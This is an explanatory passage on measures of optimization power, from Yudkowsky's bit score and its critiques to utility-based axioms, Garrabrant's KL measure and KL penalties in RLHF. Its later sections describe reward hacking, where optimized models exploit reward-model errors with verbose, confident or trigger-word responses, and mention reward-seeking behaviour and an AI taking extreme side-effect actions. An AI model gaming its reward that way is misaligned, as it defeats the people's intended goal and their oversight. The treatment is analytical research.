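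A commenter named Toby gave a more extreme case under Yudkowsky's second post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. One program has to output ten million bits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all 1s and all 0s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code are enough. Another program has to output the same number of bits, but they must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that someone who could only submit whole strings to a black box, and learn whether they passed, would find a string of identical bits harder to hit than a song. The task looks easy because people see the short program at once. In his view, how impressive a solution seems to a human is a more complicated notion that one would have to build from optimization power and facts about humans.

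Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had made the same objection in general terms in a comment on the first post. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if outcomes improve smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if following the improvements leads away from it. Suppose a grid has ten axes with 1,000 positions along each, and points nearer the centre rank higher. Reaching the single best point scores about 100 bits and would take 10³⁰ random draws, but a program that adjusts one axis at a time needs only 10,000 tests. Using twenty axes doubles the score and squares the number of draws, but the program needs only twice as many tests.

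Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used are three different things. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue only had to do their work once and could then win games by pressing a button, but the machine still had to find good moves in every game. Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had offered the score as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get an enormous score. He thought the only way to avoid this problem was a strong belief in "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Legg was right about the original claim. Under Yudkowsky's distinction, the score can still describe results, but it can no longer be used to rank minds.

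Most of an optimizer's bits can also come from its surroundings. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so becomes a more powerful optimizer than Einstein. An easy goal, on the other hand, limits the score, so a low score doesn't guarantee that an optimizer's side effects are small. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then surrounds the sun with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone.

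### Time, computation and trials

The definition ignores the resources a search uses. Tim Tyler, another commenter in 2008, pointed out that the "best" algorithm by this measure is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and picks the best. Yudkowsky had accounted for resources in a separate measure, intelligence, which he suggested calculating by dividing optimization power by the time, computation and materials used. By this standard he called evolution stupid, since human engineers need vastly less of all three than a global ecosystem does.

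In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant defended the undivided score on the grounds that time in the real world is limited. If an AI will be smashed within a year unless it produces a result, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic replied that ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search would then get different scores. The defender accepted this, because the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. This position is consistent, but it means that a program's optimization power depends on where and for how long it runs.

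Dividing optimization power by the resources used also creates problems. *Seq rerun measuring optimization power*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, includes a suggestion to measure bits per second, and the reply that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. The ratio also depends on when the search stops. Someone who draws N times from a continuous baseline and keeps the best result scores about log₂N + 0.83 bits on average. That is 10.8 bits for 1,000 draws and 20.8 bits for a million, so the longer run scores about 520 times fewer bits per draw, even though the method is the same.

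Repetition similarly inflates the undivided score. A robot that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits each time, but solving two puzzles scores 6 bits because the probabilities of independent events multiply. One commenter found it odd that a robot would become more powerful when switched on again, and proposed averaging over runs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise defines an action's optimization power as the average score of its possible outcomes. An action that leads to the best of eight outcomes half the time and the second-best otherwise has an optimization power of 2.5 bits.

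### Bits as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky wanted the score partly as a way to detect optimizers. It measures how surprising an outcome would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. A 30-bit outcome would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening by accident, so it is a reason to suspect that something aimed for it. The observer may not need to know the final goal. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery in space with cables that turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. Such cables carry electricity extremely well, whatever the electricity is for.

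But every outcome ranks first under some set of preferences. Thirty coin tosses always produce some string of heads and tails, and if a mind wanted exactly that string, the result would count as 30 bits of optimization. Altair noted that the same problem applies to whole histories, since any system looks like a strong optimizer if you declare whatever path it followed to be its goal.

Yudkowsky's safeguard was minimum message length, a form of Occam's razor in which the best explanation is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained. A random-looking string of 30 coin tosses takes 30 bits to write down, and stating that a mind wanted this string takes at least as many, so adding the goal doesn't shorten the description. If all 30 tosses land heads, the goal "as many heads as possible" gives a much shorter description. But Yudkowsky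 pointed out that even then one can simply say the coin always lands heads, without assuming a mind wanted heads.

Describing a system by its goal is useful when its result is easier to predict than the steps it takes to get there. Someone playing against Deep Blue can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. Suppose random moves would beat a certain opponent once in 1,024 games, and a program beats that opponent ten times in a row. Under the random-move model, recording those wins takes 100 bits. If stating that the program tries to win and is good at it takes 30 bits, and each win then becomes nearly certain, the description is about 70 bits shorter. The economist Robin Hanson worried that any behaviour might count as optimization unless the range of possible preferences is narrow enough. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimizers keep the same preferences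 for longer than we watch them, so an observer can infer a goal from early events and test it on later ones.

A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* identifies a statistical error in treating the score as the strength of the evidence for an optimizer. The score, like a p-value, comes from the probability of getting an outcome at least this good by chance. Bayesian updating instead uses the probability of the actual outcome if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

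The correction is large in ordinary cases too. With a continuous baseline, chance produces a score between 10 and 11 bits once in 2,048 attempts. If an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, it scores in that range once in 100 attempts. The evidence therefore favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, not 1,024 to 1. Someone who initially put the probability of an optimizer at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 1 in 50.

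Yudkowsky's full procedure avoids the error because the message has to specify how powerful the mind is as well as what it wants. If the message specifies a 100-bit optimizer, a 10-bit outcome becomes harder to describe. The score alone doesn't include the mind's power.

### Choosing the baseline

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker argued that an optimization score based on surprise must depend on what someone knows. A person who fully understood an optimizer would never be surprised by its results, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the relevant surprise is how surprising the result would be if the optimizer were absent. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits, even if its owner was certain it would succeed. If the owner learns that the chance without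 the robot was only one in a million, the score rises to about 20 bits.

The same reply suggests replacing imagination with a controlled experiment that records what happens in identical messy rooms with and without the robot. The score is then based on observations instead of beliefs, at least for small numbers of bits. Estimating a chance of 1 in 2,048 requires thousands of rooms without a robot, and a 40-bit score would take more than a trillion.

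Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) asks what it would mean to remove a process such as evolution or a forest fire, which is harder to picture than removing a robot from a room. Even removing a machine could mean that its matter is gone, that it is present but inactive, or that it never existed. One commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network connection, the baseline would then give every possible signal the same probability. This would separate skill from physical strength, since a paralyzed person would no longer score lower for failing to raise an arm.

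Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random steering jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays put. Suppose the goal is an undamaged car at the end of an hour, and the chance of that is 99% with the engine off but one in 1,000 with random controls. A driver who brings the car back undamaged scores 0.01 bits against the first baseline and 10 bits against the second. The commenter thought random controls were the right zero point for intelligence, because that is how a car would be operated with no intelligence at the controls. Both positions are reasonable, since the first baseline measures the benefit of having a driver at all and the second measures the driver's skill.

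The number of bits also depends on what the observer already knows about the surroundings. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, probes land all over a cloudy planet and many of them roll to the same few places. This surprises someone who expects probes to stay roughly where they land, but not someone who knows that the planet is covered in craters. For a rocket that brings samples back to Earth, the baseline might spread the samples evenly over all the space between the planets, or only over orbits that the rocket's fuel allows. The second baseline gives fewer bits for the same flight.

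Even if all outcomes count equally, someone has to choose which outcomes to include. Tyler's example was the search for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. If that program is much shorter than 1 gigabyte, it makes little practical difference whether the search covers programs of up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10. But the larger space has about 2 to the power of 72 billion times as many programs, so finding the same program scores about 72 billion bits more. A baseline that favours short programs would remove most of this effect, but it would require choosing a programming language in which to measure their length.

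Yudkowsky considered a baseline that would also answer Legg's objection. It would give most of its probability to the solutions a searcher would try first, so solutions to easy problems would no longer be improbable and would score low. He thought people do something like this when they dismiss a machine's achievement as obvious. But he noted that whoever chooses such a baseline brings their own intelligence into the measurement.

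If the ranking of outcomes is fixed, changing the baseline cannot reverse the order of two scores, because a better outcome is never more likely to be matched by chance. The baseline does determine how many bits separate them and how achievements in different tasks compare. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the choice of a default distribution "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but the score reflects this only if the baseline gives tacos a lower probability in the desert. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to provide.

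## Replacing rankings with utilities, and an impossibility result

Even with an agreed baseline, optimization power ignores how much better one outcome is than the next. If three outcomes are equally likely, the second-best scores log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Armstrong raised this problem in *How to measure optimisation power*, writing that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply called this a strength of the measure, because such a case means that the universe leaves little room for improvement. But recognizing such a case requires knowing how much value each step up the ranking adds, as well as the number of bits.

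A ranking also can't settle a choice between gambles. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair gave an example with five outcomes, A to E, from worst to best. One action has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. Another has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions are worth 2.4 on average, so a slight change in the value of E would determine which action is better. With five equally likely outcomes as the baseline, the average optimization power is 1.02 bits for the first action and 1.39 for the second. But choosing by this average means treating the bits as the value of the outcomes.

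*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, concludes that once chance is involved, measuring optimization only by how outcomes are ordered turns back into maximizing a value. In Altair's view, by contrast, optimization needs only an ordering, and utilities belong to agents, which have to choose between gambles. Natural selection never makes such a choice, since it generates random mutations, some of which die out.

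### No fixed zero and no fixed unit

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximized the average of some utility function. The choices determine the utilities only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, so utilities of 0, 1 and 2 describe the same agent as utilities of 10, 30 and 50. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but a temperature halfway between two others on one scale is also halfway between them on the other. A sound measure of optimization must therefore stay the same when the utilities are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number.

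In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair tried dividing the rate at which expected utility grows by the absolute value of expected utility. Multiplying every utility by 2 leaves this measure unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. A rise from 10 to 20 is a gain of 100%, but if 90 is added to every utility, the same rise goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, because an optimizer with no resources can't do anything. That zero would have to come from something other than the agent's choices between gambles.

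### Utility as code length

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, found a way to turn utilities into bits. Imagine a code with short descriptions for worlds that contain a house and long ones for worlds that contain only piles of lumber. Building the house then shortens the description of the world. The same construction works for any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes:

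1. Give each outcome x the probability q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes.
2. The best code for q describes x in log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂Z − u(x) bits, so each extra unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter.
3. Let pₐ be the distribution of outcomes that action a produces. The average length of the description is the cross-entropy of pₐ and q, which is Σ pₐ(x) log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂Z − (expected utility of a).

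Since log₂Z is the same for every action, the action with the lowest cross-entropy is the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then Z is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A safe action always leads to the middle outcome. A gamble leads to the best outcome with probability 3/4 and otherwise to the worst. The table compares the two actions before and after doubling the utilities.

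| Utilities | Code lengths, worst to best (bits) | Safe action | Gamble | Gamble's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.81, 1.81, 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 4.39, 2.39, 0.39 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

Both versions describe the same preferences, so both favour the gamble, but its advantage is half a bit in one version and one bit in the other.

In a review of the post, Leon Lang compared the equivalence to fitting a statistical model in reverse, because an optimizer adjusts the world until a fixed model describes it briefly, rather than adjusting the model. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory, organisms act to reduce the mismatch between their predictions and their senses. Matt MacDermott, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, pointed out that one part of Friston's formula is exactly this cross-entropy. Another part rewards gaining information.

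Cross-entropy is also the sum of the entropy of pₐ and the divergence D(pₐ‖q). Wentworth interpreted these terms as two aims, making the world more predictable and making it resemble the model q. An action that gave the three outcomes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 would match the model perfectly, but its cross-entropy would be 1.38 bits, which is worse than the gamble and much worse than the 0.81 bits of an action that guarantees the best outcome. Optimizing reduces to matching the model only when the agent can't change the entropy.

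None of this provides a unit of optimization. Wentworth noted that every utility function corresponds to a whole family of models, one for each way of scaling the utilities. MacDermott concluded from this that one action's extra bits over another are just its extra units of expected utility. Letting utility grow without limit doesn't help either. If the largest possible number of paperclips rises forever, so does the length of every description. Only the differences between lengths stay finite, and these are differences in utility.

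Wentworth still argued, in reply to a commenter, that compression gives changes a meaningful size. The commenter had imagined an agent that dislikes a quarter of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and likes the rest equally. Picking out one liked state takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying the agent narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, which Wentworth took as a sign that the agent is easy to satisfy. But the 0.42 bits come from counting states, as in the ranking-based measure. In the code built from utilities, descriptions of liked states are 1 bit shorter than those of disliked states if the utilities are 0 and 1, and 10 bits shorter if the same preferences are written as 0 and 10.

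### Measuring from the worst outcome

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, from May 2023, MacDermott hoped to find a unit for optimization that works as widely as Shannon's bit. One attempt kept the form of the ranking-based score but replaced probability with expected utility, counted from the worst outcome w:

score(x) = −log₂ (S(x) / S).

S is the sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes y, and S(x) is the same sum over only the outcomes at least as good as x. Adding a constant to the utilities or rescaling them doesn't change the score.

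The formula doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. With three outcomes, the second-best always scores zero, however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum. MacDermott rejected the formula for another reason: the score depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome can't happen. The table uses three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and adds a fourth outcome with probability zero.

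| Impossible outcome | Score of the middle outcome (bits) | Score of the best outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.585 |
| Utility of −10 | 0.521 | 1.459 |
| Utility of −1,000,000 | 0.585 | 1.585 |

Making an impossible outcome worse raises the score towards the ranking-based one, so the utilities gradually stop mattering. MacDermott wrote that a bad enough impossible outcome could make the score arbitrarily low. The direction is wrong, but the objection still holds, because a catastrophe that nobody can cause shouldn't affect the score. One commenter proposed measuring utility from what would happen by default instead of from the worst outcome, but that makes S zero, and the formula divides by S.

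### Seven requirements

In August 2023 MacDermott and a co-author listed what they wanted from a measure in *Optimisation Measures* (2023). The measure compares an action's distribution of outcomes, pₐ, with a default distribution p, given a utility function. They asked for the following:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly (continuity).
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
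3. Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher (strict monotonicity).
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the weighted average of the two actions' scores (convex-linearity).
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

The last requirement is informal. An interesting measure would give insights that are hard to get from expected utility directly, and a measure is weird if, for example, it depends on impossible outcomes.

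The ranking-based measure fails the first, fourth and fifth requirements. For instance, take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.585 bits. An even gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.792 bits.

MacDermott and his co-author proved that any measure meeting the first six requirements is just expected utility in different units, which makes it uninteresting. The proof has four steps:

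1. By convex-linearity, an action's score is the average of f(x), the score for reaching x with certainty, over the outcomes the action produces.
2. By strict monotonicity, averages of f must rank gambles exactly as averages of u do. Suppose the utilities are 0, 4 and 10. The middle outcome is then as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst, so both must have the same score. Otherwise someone could improve the lower-scoring one very slightly, making it the better of the two while its score was still lower. So f places the middle outcome 40% of the way from worst to best, just as u does. The same reasoning applies to every outcome, which means that f = c × u + b for some positive c.
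3. By the fourth requirement, the default itself must score zero. This fixes b and leaves a score of c × (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default).
4. By the two invariance requirements, c must halve when the utilities double and stay the same when someone adds a constant. So c is 1/s, where s is some measure of how spread out the utilities are.

The requirements leave the choice of s almost entirely open. A commenter on the first post had already proposed two measures of this form and advised giving up on bits. One is the number of standard deviations by which an action improves on the default, and the other is the improvement as a share of the largest possible one. If the default makes outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, the gamble from the earlier example raises expected utility from 1 to 1.5, which scores 0.61 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.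 For a given agent and default, every measure of this form ranks actions identically. The authors conceded that a subtler choice of s might still be interesting, but called their theorem "moderately strong evidence" against that.

The theorem therefore describes which measures satisfy the six formal requirements, and the impossibility comes from the informal seventh. The six also strictly contradict each other, but only if the measure must cover agents that are indifferent to everything. By the second requirement, repeatedly halving all the utilities never changes the score. In the limit the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, so every action leaves expected utility unchanged and must score zero. By continuity the score must then have been zero all along, which violates strict monotonicity. If the measure can exclude such agents, dividing the gain in expected utility by the gap between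 the best and worst utilities meets all six requirements.

### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure defines disturbance, independently of any goal, as the KL divergence D(p‖p′) between the default p and a new distribution p′. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would raise expected utility at least as much as the action did, so any disturbance beyond that minimum adds nothing to the score.

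In the three-outcome example, the gamble raises expected utility to 1.5. The distribution closest to the default with that expected utility gives the outcomes probabilities of 13.7%, 22.6% and 63.7%, from worst to best, so the gamble scores 0.303 bits. The safe action changes the default greatly but leaves expected utility at 1, so it scores zero. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

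When the only outcomes are success and failure, the chance of success determines the distribution. The table assumes that success has a 50% chance by default. Its last column uses D(p′‖p), which reverses the order of the two distributions.

| Chance of success | Garrabrant's score (bits) | Score with the order reversed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 0.737 | 0.531 |
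| 99% | 2.33 | 0.919 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear. Someone who takes the action that succeeds 90% of the time half the time, and otherwise leaves things alone, succeeds 70% of the time. Convex-linearity would require a score of 0.368 bits, the average of 0.737 and zero, but the measure gives 0.126.

The authors thought his measure interesting and "not obviously weird", but impossible outcomes can also distort it. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and someone adds a prize worth 1,000 that neither the default nor the action can produce. A distribution close to the default that gives the prize a 0.04% chance has the same expected utility as the 90% action, so the action's score drops from 0.737 bits to less than 0.001.

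Reversing the order solves this problem, because D(p′‖p) is infinite for any distribution that includes an outcome impossible under the default. It also gives certain success a finite score, equal to the ranking-based score for the best outcome. But the measure loses some continuity, because the score of an action that guarantees the best outcome drops suddenly if a second outcome becomes equally good.

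### Which requirement to give up

Convex-linearity seems the easiest requirement to give up. It was meant to give each outcome its own score, just as each outcome in Shannon's theory has a surprise whose average is the entropy. But entropy itself isn't convex-linear. A coin that always lands heads has zero entropy, and so does one that always lands tails, but if you pick one of the two at random and toss it, the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. The analogy with Shannon is therefore a poor reason to insist on convex-linearity.

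A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth requirements instead. Someone who wants to maximize income could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even if the robbery is harder to pull off. One reply was that a measure might reasonably credit only useful optimization. The disagreement is about what "optimization" should mean. Armstrong wanted to measure how good a result is, while the commenter wanted to measure how hard it is to achieve, and we shouldn't expect a single number to measure both.

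Invariance is the hardest to give up, because without it the score depends on how someone happens to write the utilities down. An outside unit could replace it, and some problems come with one, such as dollars or lives saved. Another commenter suggested that real agents might choose better options more often but not always, in which case the randomness of their choices would set a scale. Such a unit would apply only to one problem or agent, whereas the aim was something as universal as the bit.

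They also suspected that following Shannon so closely put "form over substance", and that clear uses should guide the search. Their theorem concerns axioms, so it doesn't rule out a measure with an operational meaning. Both versions of Garrabrant's measure have such a meaning through the KL divergence. For his own version, it comes from Stein's lemma. Suppose an optimizer must outperform the default by a certain amount while resembling it as closely as possible. Over n independent attempts, the chance that the best statistical test mistakes the optimizer for the default shrinks like 2^(−n × score), and no other way of doing equally well would be harder to detect.

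The reversed version measures how hard it is to match an average result by luck. By Sanov's theorem, the chance that the default does at least as well on average over n attempts shrinks roughly as 2^(−n × score). For a 90% success rate against a fair coin, the exact chance, converted to bits per attempt, is 0.654 over 10 attempts, 0.559 over 100 and 0.535 over 1,000, approaching the score of 0.531. The reversed version extends the ranking-based score from single outcomes to averages, and it accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. When an optimizer does the same task twice independently and the utilities add up, the reversed score exactly doubles, while Garrabrant's rises only from 0.737 bits to 1.25. MacDermott and his co-author had named this kind of additivity as the next thing to study.

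Both tasks compare an optimizer's results with those of chance. Neither one limits how well an optimizer with given abilities can do.

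## KL divergence as a budget for optimizing language models

Developers of language models use D(p′‖p), the KL divergence in the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, to track how far tuning has moved a model. They can easily use the model before tuning as the baseline p, because it already assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to get high scores from it. The reward model makes mistakes, and too much training against it can produce nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty of λ × D(tuned model‖starting model) from the score, where a larger λ keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human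 Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026.

The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that information theorists have known this solution since the 1960s and 1970s. Developers can approximate this policy without training. In "soft best-of-n" sampling, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) analyses, the model generates several responses and a program picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses more weight.

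OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as the amount of optimization done. If a program samples until a response falls in a chosen set, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. Accepting only the top sixteenth of responses therefore gives a divergence of 4 bits, which is also the optimization power of a response exactly at that threshold.

### Three counts for best-of-n sampling

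In ordinary best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses independently and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the divergence follows in four steps:

1. Replace each score by its rank u, the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1.
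2. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The selected rank therefore has density n × uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over selected responses, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).
4. The average of ln u over selected responses is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.443 bits). The table compares the divergence with two other measures of the same process.

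| n | KL divergence (bits) | log₂n (bits) | Expected optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 15.87 | 16.71 |

For n = 16, selection can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 16, or 4 bits. Only responses near the very top get that factor. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor over all selected responses, including lower-ranked ones, and comes to 2.65 bits. Expected optimization power is higher because it measures how rare it is to do at least as well as the selected response, and even a single random draw averages 1.44 bits on that measure. Anyone who reports the bits of optimization in a best-of-16 sampler therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

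Many papers treated the formula for the divergence as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that when the set of possible responses is finite, the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward model prefers yes, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit for any n, but the formula gives 2.65 bits for n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to generate the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.001 bits.

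### What a budget permits

Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of response, such as a correct proof or an insult, with probability q. A tuned model can produce it with probability p only if its divergence from the starting model is at least

d(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the binary divergence, the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities p and q. The converse follows from a version of the data-processing inequality, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows for the probability of solving a mathematics problem. Someone who learns only whether the event happened can't distinguish the two models better than someone who sees the whole response.

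Multiplying the probability of every response in the event by p/q, and that of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q), reaches the limit, with a divergence of exactly d(p‖q). Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove that the limit holds and can be reached for a broad class of divergences that includes KL.

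The theorem gives a KL budget an exact meaning for the task of making a chosen event more likely, because it converts bits into probabilities. But the task already includes a limit on KL, as did the game that Eysenbach et al. analysed for skills, so the theorem gives no reason to limit KL instead of something else.

A budget of 5 bits can raise the probability of an event from about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) to 29%, far more than the 32-fold increase one might expect. The budget limits an average over the tuned model's responses, so the model can make a few responses vastly more likely if it changes the rest only slightly. Here, responses in the event contribute 18.2 bits each but make up only 29.4% of the total, and the others contribute −0.5 bits each. The average is 0.294 × 18.2 − 0.706 × 0.5, or about 5 bits.

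Best-of-86 sampling also has a divergence of 5 bits, but it can't make any response more than 86 times as likely. The table compares the two, assuming the event consists of the highest-scoring responses. The last column uses the chi-squared divergence as the budget instead. This is the average, under the starting model, of the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. A chi-squared budget of 31 is just enough to make a 1-in-32 event certain, as is a KL budget of 5 bits.

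| Starting probability | Highest with 5 bits of KL | With best-of-86 | Highest with a chi-squared budget of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 60% | 8.1% | 17% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 29% | 0.0082% | 0.54% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 5.3% | below 10⁻²⁶ % | below 10⁻¹² % |

Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, in general, the highest attainable probability of a rare action with original probability q shrinks only like 1/log(1/q) under a fixed KL budget, but like the square root of q under a chi-squared budget. He also showed that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, a common technique, amounts to optimizing under a chi-squared budget whose size is determined automatically by the data. This tighter limit makes progress slow. If a policy chooses equally between actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of this training raises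 its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

A finite KL budget rules out anything the starting model would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this as an advantage over limiting the largest change in any event's probability, since a limit of 10 percentage points would let an event with zero probability under the starting model happen a tenth of the time. But language models give almost every string some probability, so a finite budget rules out few strings completely. The paper also warns against relying on a starting model that learned by imitating trusted behaviour. In an unprecedented situation, even an ideal imitator can't rule out simple reward-seeking behaviour, so a modest budget may be enough to make that behaviour common.

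The bound can also help judge evidence. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) compare the bits that a passage of evidence supplies with the bits needed to raise a language model's probability for a claim to a target level. Given a random supported claim and a random unsupported one, this comparison ranks the supported claim higher 91% of the time.

### Quality rises and then falls

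The event bound doesn't indicate whether the event is desirable. A reward model may give high scores to answers that are verbose and confident-sounding but no more helpful, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes, or to rare words that happen to trigger its errors. These errors matter more as optimization makes high-scoring responses more common.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and treated the large model's scores as true quality.

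True quality rose at first and then fell, while the scores from the smaller models kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores.

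Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both when it improved true quality and when it reduced it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because some changes increase KL without affecting the reward. For example, a model that learned to start every response with a word that previously started one in a million would raise its KL by about 20 bits without improving its responses. A KL budget therefore sets only an upper limit on what optimization can achieve.

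At a given KL divergence, true quality was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats (14.4 bits) before true quality declined. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. The 10-nat figure describes particular reward models from 2022 and isn't a general safety threshold.

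The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning fitted results from these methods with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Later work has tried changing the scores, the selection rule or the underlying model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) instead keeps ordinary best-of-n and chooses n using records that contain one observed reward per prompt.

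### How much budget the data can support

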